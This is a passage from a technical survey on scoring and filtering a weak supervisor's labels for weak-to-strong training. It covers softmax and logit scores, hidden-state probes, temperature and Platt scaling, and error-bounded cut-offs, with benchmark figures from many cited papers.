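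Cacioli's experiment with Gemma 3 4B shows that the range of confidence targets used in fine-tuning can strongly affect the result. He ran the model ten times on each of 2,000 trivia questions, then fine-tuned it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right. His preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. An exploratory rerun with all 2,000 questions raised AUROC to 0.774, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at chance.

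The rerun model almost always stated a confidence of 5% or 95%. On the test set, 77.1% of the 498 answers at 95% were right, but a filter selecting only the best 100 of them would again have to choose at random. Overall accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. These training methods also need true answers, which Cacioli's method uses to count the successes. With 2,000 true answers, one could instead train a probe or recalibrate a token score. Miao and Ungar's repair estimates accuracy with a probe and then steers the stated confidence to match. This improves calibration four- to sevenfold, but a filter could use the probe's estimate directly.

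### Which score to take from a small labeller

For a labeller with up to about 9 billion parameters and a fixed set of classes, the renormalised token probability is a better default than verbalized confidence. It takes almost no extra compute, has many distinct values, and was much closer to accuracy on hard questions. There is less evidence that it is better at ranking labels by how likely they are to be correct in models this small, and that evidence comes mainly from Gemma 3 4B and a related entropy score. None of these comparisons included a student trained on labels chosen by verbalized confidence.

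The token score has to be for the label that goes into the training set. Karmakar and Chatterjee took their scores from a separate one-token reply, and a model that reasons at length first may choose a different letter from the one in that reply. For free-form labels, where the probability is spread over many wordings, the "True" probability is worth testing alongside the length-normalised one, preferably with solved examples in the prompt.

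If the service returns only text, verbalized confidence and repeated sampling may be the only available signals. A histogram of the first few hundred verbalized values will show whether they cluster at the top of the scale before anyone pays for true labels. Cacioli's screening rule rejects a score outright if it has fewer than three distinct values or if more than 95% of them fall on the same side of 50%. Counting the replies that contain no usable number is also useful. With one prompt wording, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for only 0.2% of film reviews and 0.6% of news items, so a filter would have to drop the rest or keep them without a confidence value.

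## Benchmarks of other error-detection scores

Softmax confidence is one of several scores computed from a supervisor's token probabilities. Other scores use its raw logits, internal activations or training data. Papers that introduce alternatives to softmax confidence usually report gains over it, but the gains tend to shrink when researchers test many scores under the same conditions. In two-class tasks, several of the alternatives can't rank labels any better than softmax confidence does.

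### How good is the baseline?

Hendrycks and Gimpel set the standard test in 2016 by measuring how well softmax confidence separates an ordinary classifier's errors from its correct answers. Besides CIFAR-100, they tested these tasks:

| Task | Error rate | Mean confidence on errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 86% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 80% | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, two classes | 11.9% | 74% | 0.82 |
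| Newsgroup topics, 15 classes | 7.3% | 53% | 0.89 |
| News topics, 40 classes | 7.6% | 62% | 0.91 |
| Parts of speech in newspapers | 3.7% | 71% | 0.96 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 69% | 0.89 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential function in the softmax, which can turn small changes in the logits into large changes in probability. They still proposed softmax confidence as the baseline for new methods, because correct predictions tend to get higher confidence than errors.

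AUROC was lowest on film reviews, the only two-class task. The number of classes may not be the reason, because that task's classifier was also very simple and averaged word vectors. Its scores would still be useful for filtering labels. If the scores of correct and incorrect labels are normally distributed with equal spread, then at an AUROC of 0.82, keeping the top-scoring half would raise the share of correct labels from 88% to about 97%.

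### Other scores from the same outputs

$p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest probabilities, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two largest logits. The table shows the common scores for the film review from the beginning, with logits 3, 1 and 0, and for a second review whose logits are each 2 higher. Low entropy and a low Gini index mean high confidence.

| Score | Formula | Logits 3, 1, 0 | Logits 5, 3, 2 |
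|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | $p_{(1)}$ | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Softmax margin | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logit margin | $z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$ | 2 | 2 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Gini index | $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Maximum logit | $z_{(1)}$ | 3 | 5 |
| Energy score | $\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$ | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The margins compare the top class with the runner-up, while entropy and the Gini index depend on every class. With three classes, these scores can disagree. For example, probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0 have a higher maximum and lower entropy than 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225, but a smaller softmax margin.

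Maximum logit and energy also depend on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax removes. Cross-entropy depends only on the softmax probabilities, so training doesn't directly control this level. The level may reflect how familiar an input is, but it doesn't necessarily track correctness.

DOCTOR (Granese et al., 2021) rejects an item when the Gini index is too large relative to $\sum_k p_k^2$. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, show that this gives the same ranking as the Gini index alone. A second version of DOCTOR gives the same ranking as softmax confidence. The original paper reported different results for that version and softmax confidence, a difference that Cattelan and Silva suspect came from numerical imprecision. A variant with fuller access to the model also changes each input slightly before scoring it, which requires gradients.

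Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, generalise the Gini index by giving every pair of classes its own weight:

$$s = \sum_i \sum_j d_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j, \qquad d_{ii} = 0$$

If all the other weights are 1, $s$ is the Gini index. Otherwise the method learns them from labelled examples of right and wrong predictions:

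$$d_{ij} \propto \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda\, E_{\text{wrong}}[p_i p_j] - (1-\lambda)\, E_{\text{right}}[p_i p_j]\bigr)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two groups. A pair of classes gets a large weight if the classifier tends to split its probability between them when it is wrong. On CIFAR-10, cats and dogs are such a pair.

### Two classes leave only one ranking

With two classes, the probabilities are $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is the softmax confidence and is at least 0.5. The other scores then become

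$$p_{(1)} - p_{(2)} = 2p - 1, \qquad z_{(1)} - z_{(2)} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad 1 - \sum_k p_k^2 = 2p(1-p)$$

Both margins rise with $p$, and the Gini index falls. Entropy falls too, because its slope is

$$\frac{dH}{dp} = -\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is above 0.5. All these scores therefore put the labels in the same order, with the same AUROC and the same purity at every coverage. Dadalto and colleagues' score becomes $2d_{12}\,p(1-p)$, so the labels spent on learning the weight buy nothing.

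*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) includes a two-class task, finding tumours in tissue images. Softmax confidence and entropy both had an AUROC of 0.892 with one network and 0.981 with another, because the two scores rank two-class predictions in the same order. This equivalence also applies to much weak-to-strong work. On Burns and colleagues' true-or-false items, for example, filtering by margin or entropy would have kept the same labels as filtering by softmax confidence.

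The only difference comes from rounding. A computer rounds $p$ to exactly 1 once the logit margin exceeds about 17 with 32-bit numbers, or about 8 with 16-bit numbers, so all labels above that margin are tied. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests, a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.949 with 64-bit softmax values, 0.859 with 32-bit values and 0.693 with 16-bit values. In a two-class task, computing the logit margin directly gives the same ranking without this loss.

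A score can rank labels better than $p$ only if it uses information that $p$ does not contain. That information could come from true labels, which might show that the supervisor is more reliable when it answers "positive" than when it answers "negative" with the same confidence. It could also come from the level of the logits, the hidden states or the input itself.

### Scores that use activations or training data

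ConfidNet, from Corbière and colleagues in 2019, adds a second network that uses the classifier's internal features to predict the probability the classifier gave to the true class. In a two-class task, this target is at most 0.5 when the classifier's label is wrong, even if its softmax confidence is 0.95. However, ConfidNet is trained on the classifier's own training set, where the classifier makes few errors, a shortage that Zhu and colleagues object to.

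The trust score, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares distances to labelled training items after removing outliers:

$$\text{trust} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest item of any other class}}{\text{distance to the nearest item of the predicted class}}$$

If a supervisor labels a review "positive", and the review's distance is 2 from the nearest positive training item and 6 from the nearest negative one, its trust score is 3. The score depends on the space used to measure distance. If sarcastic reviews are close to sincere ones in that space, the score will miss them.

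A linear probe for correctness is a logistic regression on a hidden state $h$, the list of activations at one layer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) uses this form, taking $h$ from the last token before the model gives its verdict. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses a simpler version. It averages the activations over each answer, subtracts the mean for failed attempts from the mean for successful ones, and scores new attempts along the resulting direction. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' trust functions apply probes to weak labels.

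In two-class tasks, a linear probe on the last layer may miss the signal that softmax confidence provides. The positive logit minus the negative one is usually a weighted sum of the last hidden state, and confidence depends on the absolute value of that difference, which a linear probe can't compute. Fitting a separate probe for each predicted class, or adding softmax confidence as an input, would avoid this problem.

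### Image benchmarks under one protocol

Jaeger and colleagues tested scores from several research fields on six image datasets, using both new items from the training distribution and several kinds of changed data. The AUROCs below are for their convolutional networks on new items from the training distribution. Dropout averaging runs the classifier 50 times with random units switched off and averages the probabilities.

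| Score | Wildlife | Objects | Tissue | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.891 | 0.938 | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.937 | 0.929 |
| Entropy | 0.890 | 0.938 | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.938 | 0.929 |
| Maximum logit | 0.823 | 0.902 | 0.892 | 0.848 | 0.926 | 0.915 |
| ConfidNet | 0.708 | 0.938 | 0.956 | 0.889 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Dropout averaging | 0.902 | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.875 | 0.941 | 0.930 |

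Internal features can beat softmax confidence in a two-class task, as ConfidNet did by 0.064 on the tissue images. On tissue images from a different source, its advantage fell to 0.024 (0.736 against 0.712), and on the wildlife photographs it did worse than softmax confidence by 0.183. No score from the literature beat the softmax baselines across all the tests.

Small differences in AUROC also need careful interpretation here, because the scores were not always tested on identical networks. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet's AUROC was 0.015 higher than that of softmax confidence, but its classifier was less accurate (73.3% versus 75.1%). Averaged over all coverages, the error rate among the kept labels was 7.3% with ConfidNet and 7.0% with softmax confidence. Jaeger and colleagues recommend this average as the main measure because it also reflects the classifier's accuracy.

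*probly* (2026) tests newer methods on ImageNet and reaches a similar conclusion. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at rejecting errors, while evidential methods, which train a network to output its uncertainty, consistently did worse.

Dadalto and colleagues report larger gains on a different measure. They set each score's cut-off to keep 95% of the correct predictions, then measured the share of errors that also passed. For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, 25.8% of errors passed with softmax confidence, 14.3% with DOCTOR and 14.1% with the learned score. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 42.9%, 34.9% and 32.7%. AUROC was similar for all the methods.

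About half of the learned score's gain in these two tests may come from tuning. DOCTOR and the learned score used a tuned temperature and slightly altered inputs, while plain softmax confidence used neither. With both added, softmax confidence missed 19.4% and 38.3% of errors. The learned score also did not always beat DOCTOR on degraded images. With another network on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was higher on low-contrast images (0.73 against 0.66) but not on images with random noise (0.69 against 0.70).

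### Repairing a poor softmax ranking

Cattelan and Silva found bigger and more consistent gains by targeting classifiers whose softmax ranking was unusually poor. For each item, they subtract the mean logit $\bar z$, divide by a measure of the logits' overall size, and take the largest result:

$$\text{score} = \frac{z_{(1)} - \bar z}{\bigl(\sum_k |z_k - \bar z|^q\bigr)^{1/q}}$$

The only setting is the exponent $q$, which is tuned on labelled data. Xia and colleagues applied this kind of rescaling to networks trained with label smoothing.

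In Galil and colleagues' survey, EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach 95% purity at any coverage. The repair raised its AUROC from 0.773 to 0.874, and it then reached 98% purity at 55.3% coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM with ordinary softmax confidence reached the same purity at 36.2% coverage, so the more accurate classifier is now also the better one for producing a clean set. Much of the disorder in the survey came from the confidence score rather than from a lack of information in the networks.

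The repair noticeably improved 58 of the 84 ImageNet classifiers that Cattelan and Silva tested. For the others, softmax confidence was already about as good as any score computed from the logits. VGG16, an older network, had an AUROC of 0.866 with softmax confidence, 0.855 with the repair and 0.848 with the logit margin. Cattelan and Silva therefore keep softmax confidence unless the labelled sample shows a gain.

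The gains held on damaged photographs, even though the exponent had been chosen on ordinary ones and was not retuned. At the second of five damage levels, a ResNet-50 could keep 58.6% of its labels at its original accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 52.3% of labels using softmax confidence.

Cattelan and Silva trace the problem to underconfidence, not overconfidence. In a task with 1,000 classes, assigning a probability of 0.0001 to each of 998 unlikely classes takes almost 10 percentage points from the other two. If this loss varies between items for reasons unrelated to correctness, it distorts the ranking of items by confidence. The fix reduces the influence of the unlikely classes' small logits.

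A two-class task has no such unlikely classes, and the repair is harmful there. If the logit margin is $m$, the centred logits are $m/2$ and $-m/2$, so every item gets the same score, $2^{-1/q}$. All labels are therefore tied, and AUROC is 0.5.

### Detecting errors is not detecting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers designed many of these scores to spot inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph of an animal that isn't among the classes. Maximum logit, energy and Mahalanobis distance are often used this way. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an item's features lie from the training classes, allowing for how much the features normally vary.

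A score that is good at detecting unfamiliar classes isn't necessarily good at finding errors on familiar data. Jaeger and colleagues tested both tasks on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Mahalanobis distance was slightly better than softmax confidence at detecting images from CIFAR-100 classes (AUROC 0.982 against 0.972), but worse at finding the model's errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images (0.904 against 0.949).

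Suppose a supervisor labels 900 familiar items with 85% accuracy and 100 unfamiliar ones with 80% accuracy. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would remove those 100 items but raise the share of correct labels only from 84.5% to 85%, because most of the errors are on familiar items. Such a detector is more useful when the pool contains items that have no correct label among the available ones.

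### Hidden-state probes in language models

The evidence that probes beat token probabilities in language models is mixed, even within one model family. Cacioli's best probe on the smaller Gemma clearly beat first-token entropy, but Kumaran and colleagues' probe on the larger Gemma was slightly worse at ranking answers than the scaled token probability.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) trained probes to predict whether at least one of six answers to a question was correct, which is slightly different from predicting whether a particular label is correct. In one comparison between groups of questions, adding the probe to first-token entropy raised AUROC by 0.12 in a LLaMA model and 0.17 in a Gemma model. It lowered AUROC by 0.07 in a Qwen model, but that drop could be due to chance.

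A probe can also reach a high AUROC by using information that is available without the hidden states. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a probe that predicts, before the model writes a program, whether it will work. That is far above the 0.657 from prompt length alone, but prompt length is a weak baseline. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), probes reached 0.81, while a classifier using only features of the text reached 0.77 to 0.78. Adding the probe's score to those features raised AUROC by about 0.04.

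How well a question's wording predicts whether a language model will answer it correctly depends on the dataset. *HARISSA* (2026) trained a classifier on the wording alone, and its AUROC was 0.74 on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, but 0.53 on medical exam questions. A probe trained on BBH could therefore do well by learning which kinds of question are hard, and lose that advantage on questions of only one kind. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* rules this out by comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem. However, it reports the best layer without testing that choice on separate data, which tends to make a probe look better than it is.

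Probes can also fail because of the method used to set the cut-off. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested scores for Qwen3-4B on school science questions, with cut-offs meant to limit the error rate. Softmax confidence kept 84.9% of the answers and the margin 84.1%, but a linear probe kept only 5.0%. The paper attributes this to poor calibration, so the probe may have ranked the answers better than the 5.0% suggests. A trained combination of several scores kept 77.2%, also fewer than softmax confidence alone, and violated the error limit no less often.

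### What each score costs

| Score | True labels | Access | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, margins, entropy, basic DOCTOR | None | Output probabilities | Almost none |
| Maximum logit, energy | None | Logits | Almost none |
| Normalised maximum logit | Fewer than 500 for ImageNet, 100 for CIFAR-100 | Logits or all class probabilities | Trying a few exponents |
| Learned relative uncertainty | Hundreds to a few thousand, including errors | Output probabilities | Almost none |
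| Dropout averaging | None | Ability to run the model with dropout | 50 passes per item in Jaeger and colleagues' tests |
| ConfidNet | The supervisor's training labels | Internal features | Training a second network |
| Trust score | The supervisor's training labels | Training items and usually internal features | A nearest-neighbour search per item |
| Hidden-state probe | A held-out sample, including errors | Hidden states | Fitting a small classifier |

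Labels are the main expense in training a probe, and labeled errors are scarce. An audit of 500 labels from a supervisor with 90% accuracy contains only about 50 errors, while a hidden state often has thousands of dimensions. Dadalto and colleagues trained a small neural network on hidden features, using the same data they used to tune their own score. In all four tests, the network let through more errors than softmax confidence did. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34, it let through 63.3% of errors, compared with 42.9% for softmax confidence.

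For a two-class supervisor, the logit margin is therefore the sensible default. If an audit has already collected true labels, it takes little extra work to fit a strongly regularised linear probe on some of them, with the size of the margin as one input, and compare the probe's purity with the margin's on the rest.

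## Recalibration experiments and setting a threshold

The logit margin can rank a two-class supervisor's labels, but it is not a probability, and the softmax confidence computed from it is often too high. Recalibration uses true labels from an audit to correct this confidence without retraining the supervisor. The same labels can also be used to set a threshold directly, which often doesn't require recalibration.

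### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number $T$. The procedure that Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017 has four steps:

1. Set aside labelled items that the supervisor did not train on.
2. Run the supervisor on them once and store the logits.
3. Find the $T$ that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on these items.
4. Divide the logits of every new item by this $T$ before applying the softmax.

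A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it, but neither changes any label. The overfitted two-class classifier had a margin of 6 on every item, which gave it 99.8% confidence, but it was only 90% accurate on new items. A confidence of 90% corresponds to a margin of ln 9, or 2.20, so the best $T$ is 6/2.20 = 2.73. This lowers the loss on new items from 0.602 to 0.325.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so any standard one-dimensional search will find the minimum unless the supervisor made no errors in the sample. In that case, lowering $T$ always reduces the loss, and the search pushes the supervisor's confidence towards complete certainty. This can easily happen in a small audit, since a supervisor with 95% accuracy gets 50 audited items all right about 8% of the time. One safeguard is to forbid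 values of $T$ below 1.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on 19 combinations of network and dataset. These are some of their ECEs, with two alternatives described below:

| Task | Network | Labels for fitting | Before | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 5,000 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.050 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 5,000 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.065 | 0.024 |
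| Bird species | ResNet-50 | 2,897 | 0.092 | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 25,000 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.052 |
| Newsgroup topics | Averaged word vectors | 2,259 | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.036 | 0.055 |
| Film reviews, two classes | TreeLSTM | 872 | 0.066 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.017 |

Temperature scaling lowered ECE in 18 of the 19 cases. The exception was a news classifier whose ECE was already below 0.01. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), scaling also failed to help an image segmentation model that needed little correction, raising its ECE from 0.035 to 0.043. The values after scaling in the table may be too low, because Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, and the same number of bins hid at least half of the error in Kumar and colleagues' ImageNet test.

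### Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression

Platt scaling, from 1999, is for two classes. If $z$ is the positive logit minus the negative one, the new probability of "positive" is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}$$

With $b = 0$ this is temperature scaling with $T = 1/a$. The extra parameter $b$ corrects a supervisor that predicts "positive" too often or too rarely, so it can change labels as well as confidences.

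Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of the audited labels in the same bin. In the earlier audit of 100 labels, the three occupied bins had 12 of 20, 27 of 30 and 44 of 50 labels correct, so the new confidences would be 0.60, 0.90 and 0.88. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the original confidence rises. It would merge the last two of these bins, because accuracy falls between them, and give both a confidence of 71/80, or about 0.89. Normally it is fitted to individual labels, and the fit determines where the steps occur.

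These two methods can correct errors that temperature scaling can't. All of supervisor B's labels with confidence 0.95 are wrong, but in a two-class task no temperature lowers a confidence below 0.5. The $T$ that minimizes cross-entropy for B is 3.25, which changes 0.99 and 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.71. Cross-entropy falls from 0.91 to 0.53, but the exact ECE rises from 0.292 to 0.351. Isotonic regression would map the two original confidences to 1 and 0.

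More flexible methods need more labels. In an audit of 500 labels, temperature scaling uses all 500 to fit one number. Histogram binning with ten equal bins has only 50 labels per bin, so at 80% accuracy each bin's estimate has a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points. A few hundred labels are therefore usually enough for temperature or Platt scaling, while isotonic regression and histogram binning are safer with a thousand or more. Matrix scaling, which fits a full linear transformation of the logits, has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it raised the ResNet-110's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.255.

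### What rescaling does to a filter

In a two-class task, a single temperature never reorders the labels, so the most confident 20% are the same items before and after scaling.

With more classes, the order can change. Here are the confidences for two items in a ten-class task:

| Logits | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 5.8 and eight at −20 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 4.4 and nine at 0 | 0.90 | 0.501 |

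On the first item, only one other class is close to the top class in probability, and the other eight remain negligible at either temperature. On the second item, nine unlikely classes all gain probability as $T$ rises, and their combined probability reaches almost half.

Such changes seem to matter little in practice. Rabanser and Papernot scaled three image networks on CIFAR-100, and ECE improved while the distance from a perfect ordering stayed about the same. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most. Cattelan and Silva choose $T$ to minimise the error rate among kept labels, averaged over all coverages, rather than to minimise cross-entropy. This makes more sense for a filter, although with two classes the choice of $T$ doesn't affect the ordering.

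Histogram binning can make a filter worse because it gives every label in a bin the same score. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that it lowered AUROC, while isotonic regression had the highest AUROC of the methods tested. In the 100-label audit, histogram binning would also rank the labels at 0.8–0.9 above those at 0.9–1.0 because of a two-point difference that could easily be due to chance. It is better to filter on the original score and use the recalibrated one only as a probability.

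Platt scaling can change how two-class labels rank by confidence if $b$ is not zero. Suppose one item has $z = 2$ and another has $z = -2.2$, so the negative label has the higher confidence. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the values become 2.5 and −1.7, and the positive label now ranks higher. This improves the filter if the supervisor's positive labels are more reliable than its negative labels at the same original confidence.

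Rescaling confidence changes how many labels pass a fixed cut-off. At $T = 2$, a two-class label needs an original confidence of 0.988 to reach 0.90. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* reports that, on medical exam questions, recalibrated language models were more accurate on the answers above every confidence cut-off from 0.55 to 0.95. The paper presents this as a benefit for selecting answers, but much of the gain may come from keeping fewer of them, and a higher cut-off on the original scores might have improved accuracy as much.

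Soft labels also change with the temperature, and a temperature that fits single true labels well may still give poor soft labels. Annotators often disagree about a text, so the ideal soft label is the distribution of their answers. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) fitted temperatures to single labels and still found a calibration gap against human label distributions in all nine configurations tested. The gap was about thirty times larger for language than for images, and the pattern was the same with isotonic regression.

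### From easy labelled data to a harder pool

Guo and colleagues assumed that the labelled items and the new items come from the same distribution. But a weak supervisor's labelled data are often easier than the new items it has to label, because people can label easy items more cheaply and reliably.

Suppose a two-class supervisor has a margin of 6 and 95% accuracy on the easy items, and a margin of 4 and 75% accuracy on the hard ones. The best temperature for the easy items is 2.04. On the hard items, this temperature lowers confidence from 98% to 88%, which is still 13 points too high. Correcting the hard items would take a temperature of 3.64, because their margin is smaller but not by enough to reflect the loss of accuracy.

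Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. They found that recalibration on unshifted data worked less well as the shift grew, and that methods that average several models were more robust. But *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) points out that researchers long continued to test new calibration methods mainly on data like the calibration set.

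Two methods try to account for distribution shift when fitting the recalibration. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses labelled data from several domains. On three benchmarks, its method was better calibrated than existing ones on both familiar and new domains. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) needs no labels from the new domain. It corrupts familiar labelled images until the model's outputs resemble those on the new images, then recalibrates on the corrupted set. Text has no equally obvious equivalent to image corruptions such as blurring.

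A probe can also be well calibrated on a new task but rank examples little better than chance. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained their probe on chess and applied it to multiple-choice questions, its ECE was only 0.034, but its AUROC was 0.556.

### Temperatures that vary with the input

If hard items need a higher temperature than easy ones, a second model could predict the right temperature for each item. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) developed this idea for image classifiers. For language models, Xie and colleagues (2024) predict a temperature for each token from the model's hidden features. Shen and colleagues' Thermometer (2024) instead learns from several labelled tasks to predict one temperature for a new task.

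A temperature that varies by item can change how labels rank by confidence, even with two classes. For example, a label with a margin of 4 and a temperature of 4 has a scaled margin of 1, so it falls below a label with a margin of 2 and a temperature of 1, whose scaled margin is 2. Predicting a temperature for each item therefore amounts to creating a new error-detection score. This may make a filter better or worse, so the method needs a test of AUROC or purity as well as ECE. Thermometer uses a single temperature per task, so it cannot reorder two-class labels within a task.

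Retraining the supervisor is a more drastic alternative, as in Xiao and colleagues' calibration-aware fine-tuning. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) compares several such methods on preference-trained language models. Its own method, CALM, gave the most robust correction under distribution shift and largely preserved the models' abilities. But another method in the comparison lowered average accuracy on five standard benchmarks by 21.3 points, a risk that temperature scaling doesn't carry.

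### Recalibration without true labels

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* recalibrates a chat model by running it and its base version on unlabelled questions, then choosing the temperature at which the chat model's probabilities best match the base model's.

The method uses only questions on which the two models agree. Suppose the chat model chooses C from four options and the base model gives C a probability of 10%. Raising the temperature lowers the chat model's confidence in C towards 25% but never below it, so an infinite temperature gives the best match on this item. Including many such items would make the fitted temperature too high and the chat model underconfident.

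On MMLU, the method lowered Gemma-3-12B's ECE from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.097 for temperature scaling on true labels. This difference is limited evidence that the method beats using labelled data, because each of the 57 subjects had its own temperature, fitted on only about 27 validation questions. With around 250 test questions per subject, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of roughly 0.05.

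*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the questions on which the models disagree. For these, it matches how steadily each model's layers settle on its answer, and it still fits a single temperature. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE was 0.108 before recalibration, 0.078 with the agreement-only method, 0.029 with the new method and 0.015 with true labels. For Gemma-3-27B, the agreement-only method left an ECE of 0.168, and the new one left 0.052. Questions on which both models agree are probably easier than average, which would explain why fitting the temperature on them alone leaves so much overconfidence.

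Both methods depend on the base model being well calibrated on the pool, and checking this requires true labels. In the 2025 paper, recalibrating GPT-4o with the best-calibrated of three base models gave the lowest ECE.

### A cut-off with an error guarantee

For a filter on hard labels, one can use the audited labels to set the cut-off directly. Suppose a cut-off keeps $n$ of the audited labels and a share $\hat r$ of those are wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true error rate above the cut-off is at most

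$$U = \hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The rule is to choose the lowest cut-off for which $U$ stays within the target. The scores don't have to be calibrated, but if they rank labels badly, the rule keeps few labels or none.

With 200 labels kept, 8 of them wrong and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 4% + 8.7% = 12.7%. Meeting a 10% target at the same observed error rate would take about 416 kept labels. Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because its second term does not depend on the observed error rate. An exact binomial calculation gives a bound of 7.1% for 8 errors in 200, so the original 200 labels would be enough to meet the target.

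Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied the Hoeffding rule to their probe's scores for chess labels. They had true answers for 3,000 puzzles and set a target error rate of 10% with $\delta = 0.1$. The lowest cut-off that passed, 0.895, kept 16.1% of a separate pool, and the actual error rate among those labels was below 10%.

### Correcting for the number of cut-offs tried

The guarantee holds for a single cut-off chosen in advance. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried all 3,000 distinct scores as cut-offs and took the most generous one that passed, which gives chance many opportunities to produce a pass. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of cut-offs tried, $m$:

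$$U = \hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With $m = 3{,}000$, the lowest bound at any cut-off was about 15.1%, so no cut-off met the target. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore report the uncorrected result. To regain a full guarantee, they suggest either trying fewer cut-offs, such as 100, or choosing the cut-off on one part of the labelled data and computing the bound on the rest.

Both suggestions can be checked against their figures. The chosen cut-off kept 474 of the 3,000 puzzles (15.8%). About 24 of these labels must have been wrong, since the uncorrected bound came out just under 10%. The last row below assumes an even split with the same error rate in each half.

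| Procedure | Labels kept | Hoeffding bound | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, fixed in advance | 474 | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| Best of 100 cut-offs | 474 | 13.6% | 9.0% |
| Best of 3,000 cut-offs | 474 | 15.5% | 10.3% |
| Chosen on one half, checked on the other | 237 | 12.0% | 7.4% |

With Hoeffding's inequality, neither suggestion meets the 10% target at this cut-off. No other cut-off from a grid of 100 would meet it either, since a minimum of 15.1% for 3,000 cut-offs implies at least 12.4% for 100. With the exact binomial bound, both suggestions meet the target. Splitting the data gives the smaller bound and allows any number of cut-offs to be tried on the first half.

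None of these corrections helps if the pool differs from the labelled sample. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* set cut-offs on easy questions and applied them to hard ones, using another model's scores to define difficulty. Of the answers kept from a Qwen model, 23.3% were wrong, well above the target. In the reverse test, which used the model's own scores to define difficulty, a cut-off set on hard questions rejected every easy one. Auditing the pool itself is therefore still necessary when the labelled data are easier.

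## Weak-to-strong experiments that filter or weight labels by confidence

A confidence cut-off is useful only if it makes the student trained on the kept labels more accurate. Few experiments have tested this, and their results conflict. In one chess test, choosing the labels with the highest probability raised a student's accuracy by almost ten percentage points over choosing labels at random. In a mathematics test with other models, the same method left the student less accurate than random choice did, and less accurate than it was without training.

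### OpenAI's confidence threshold

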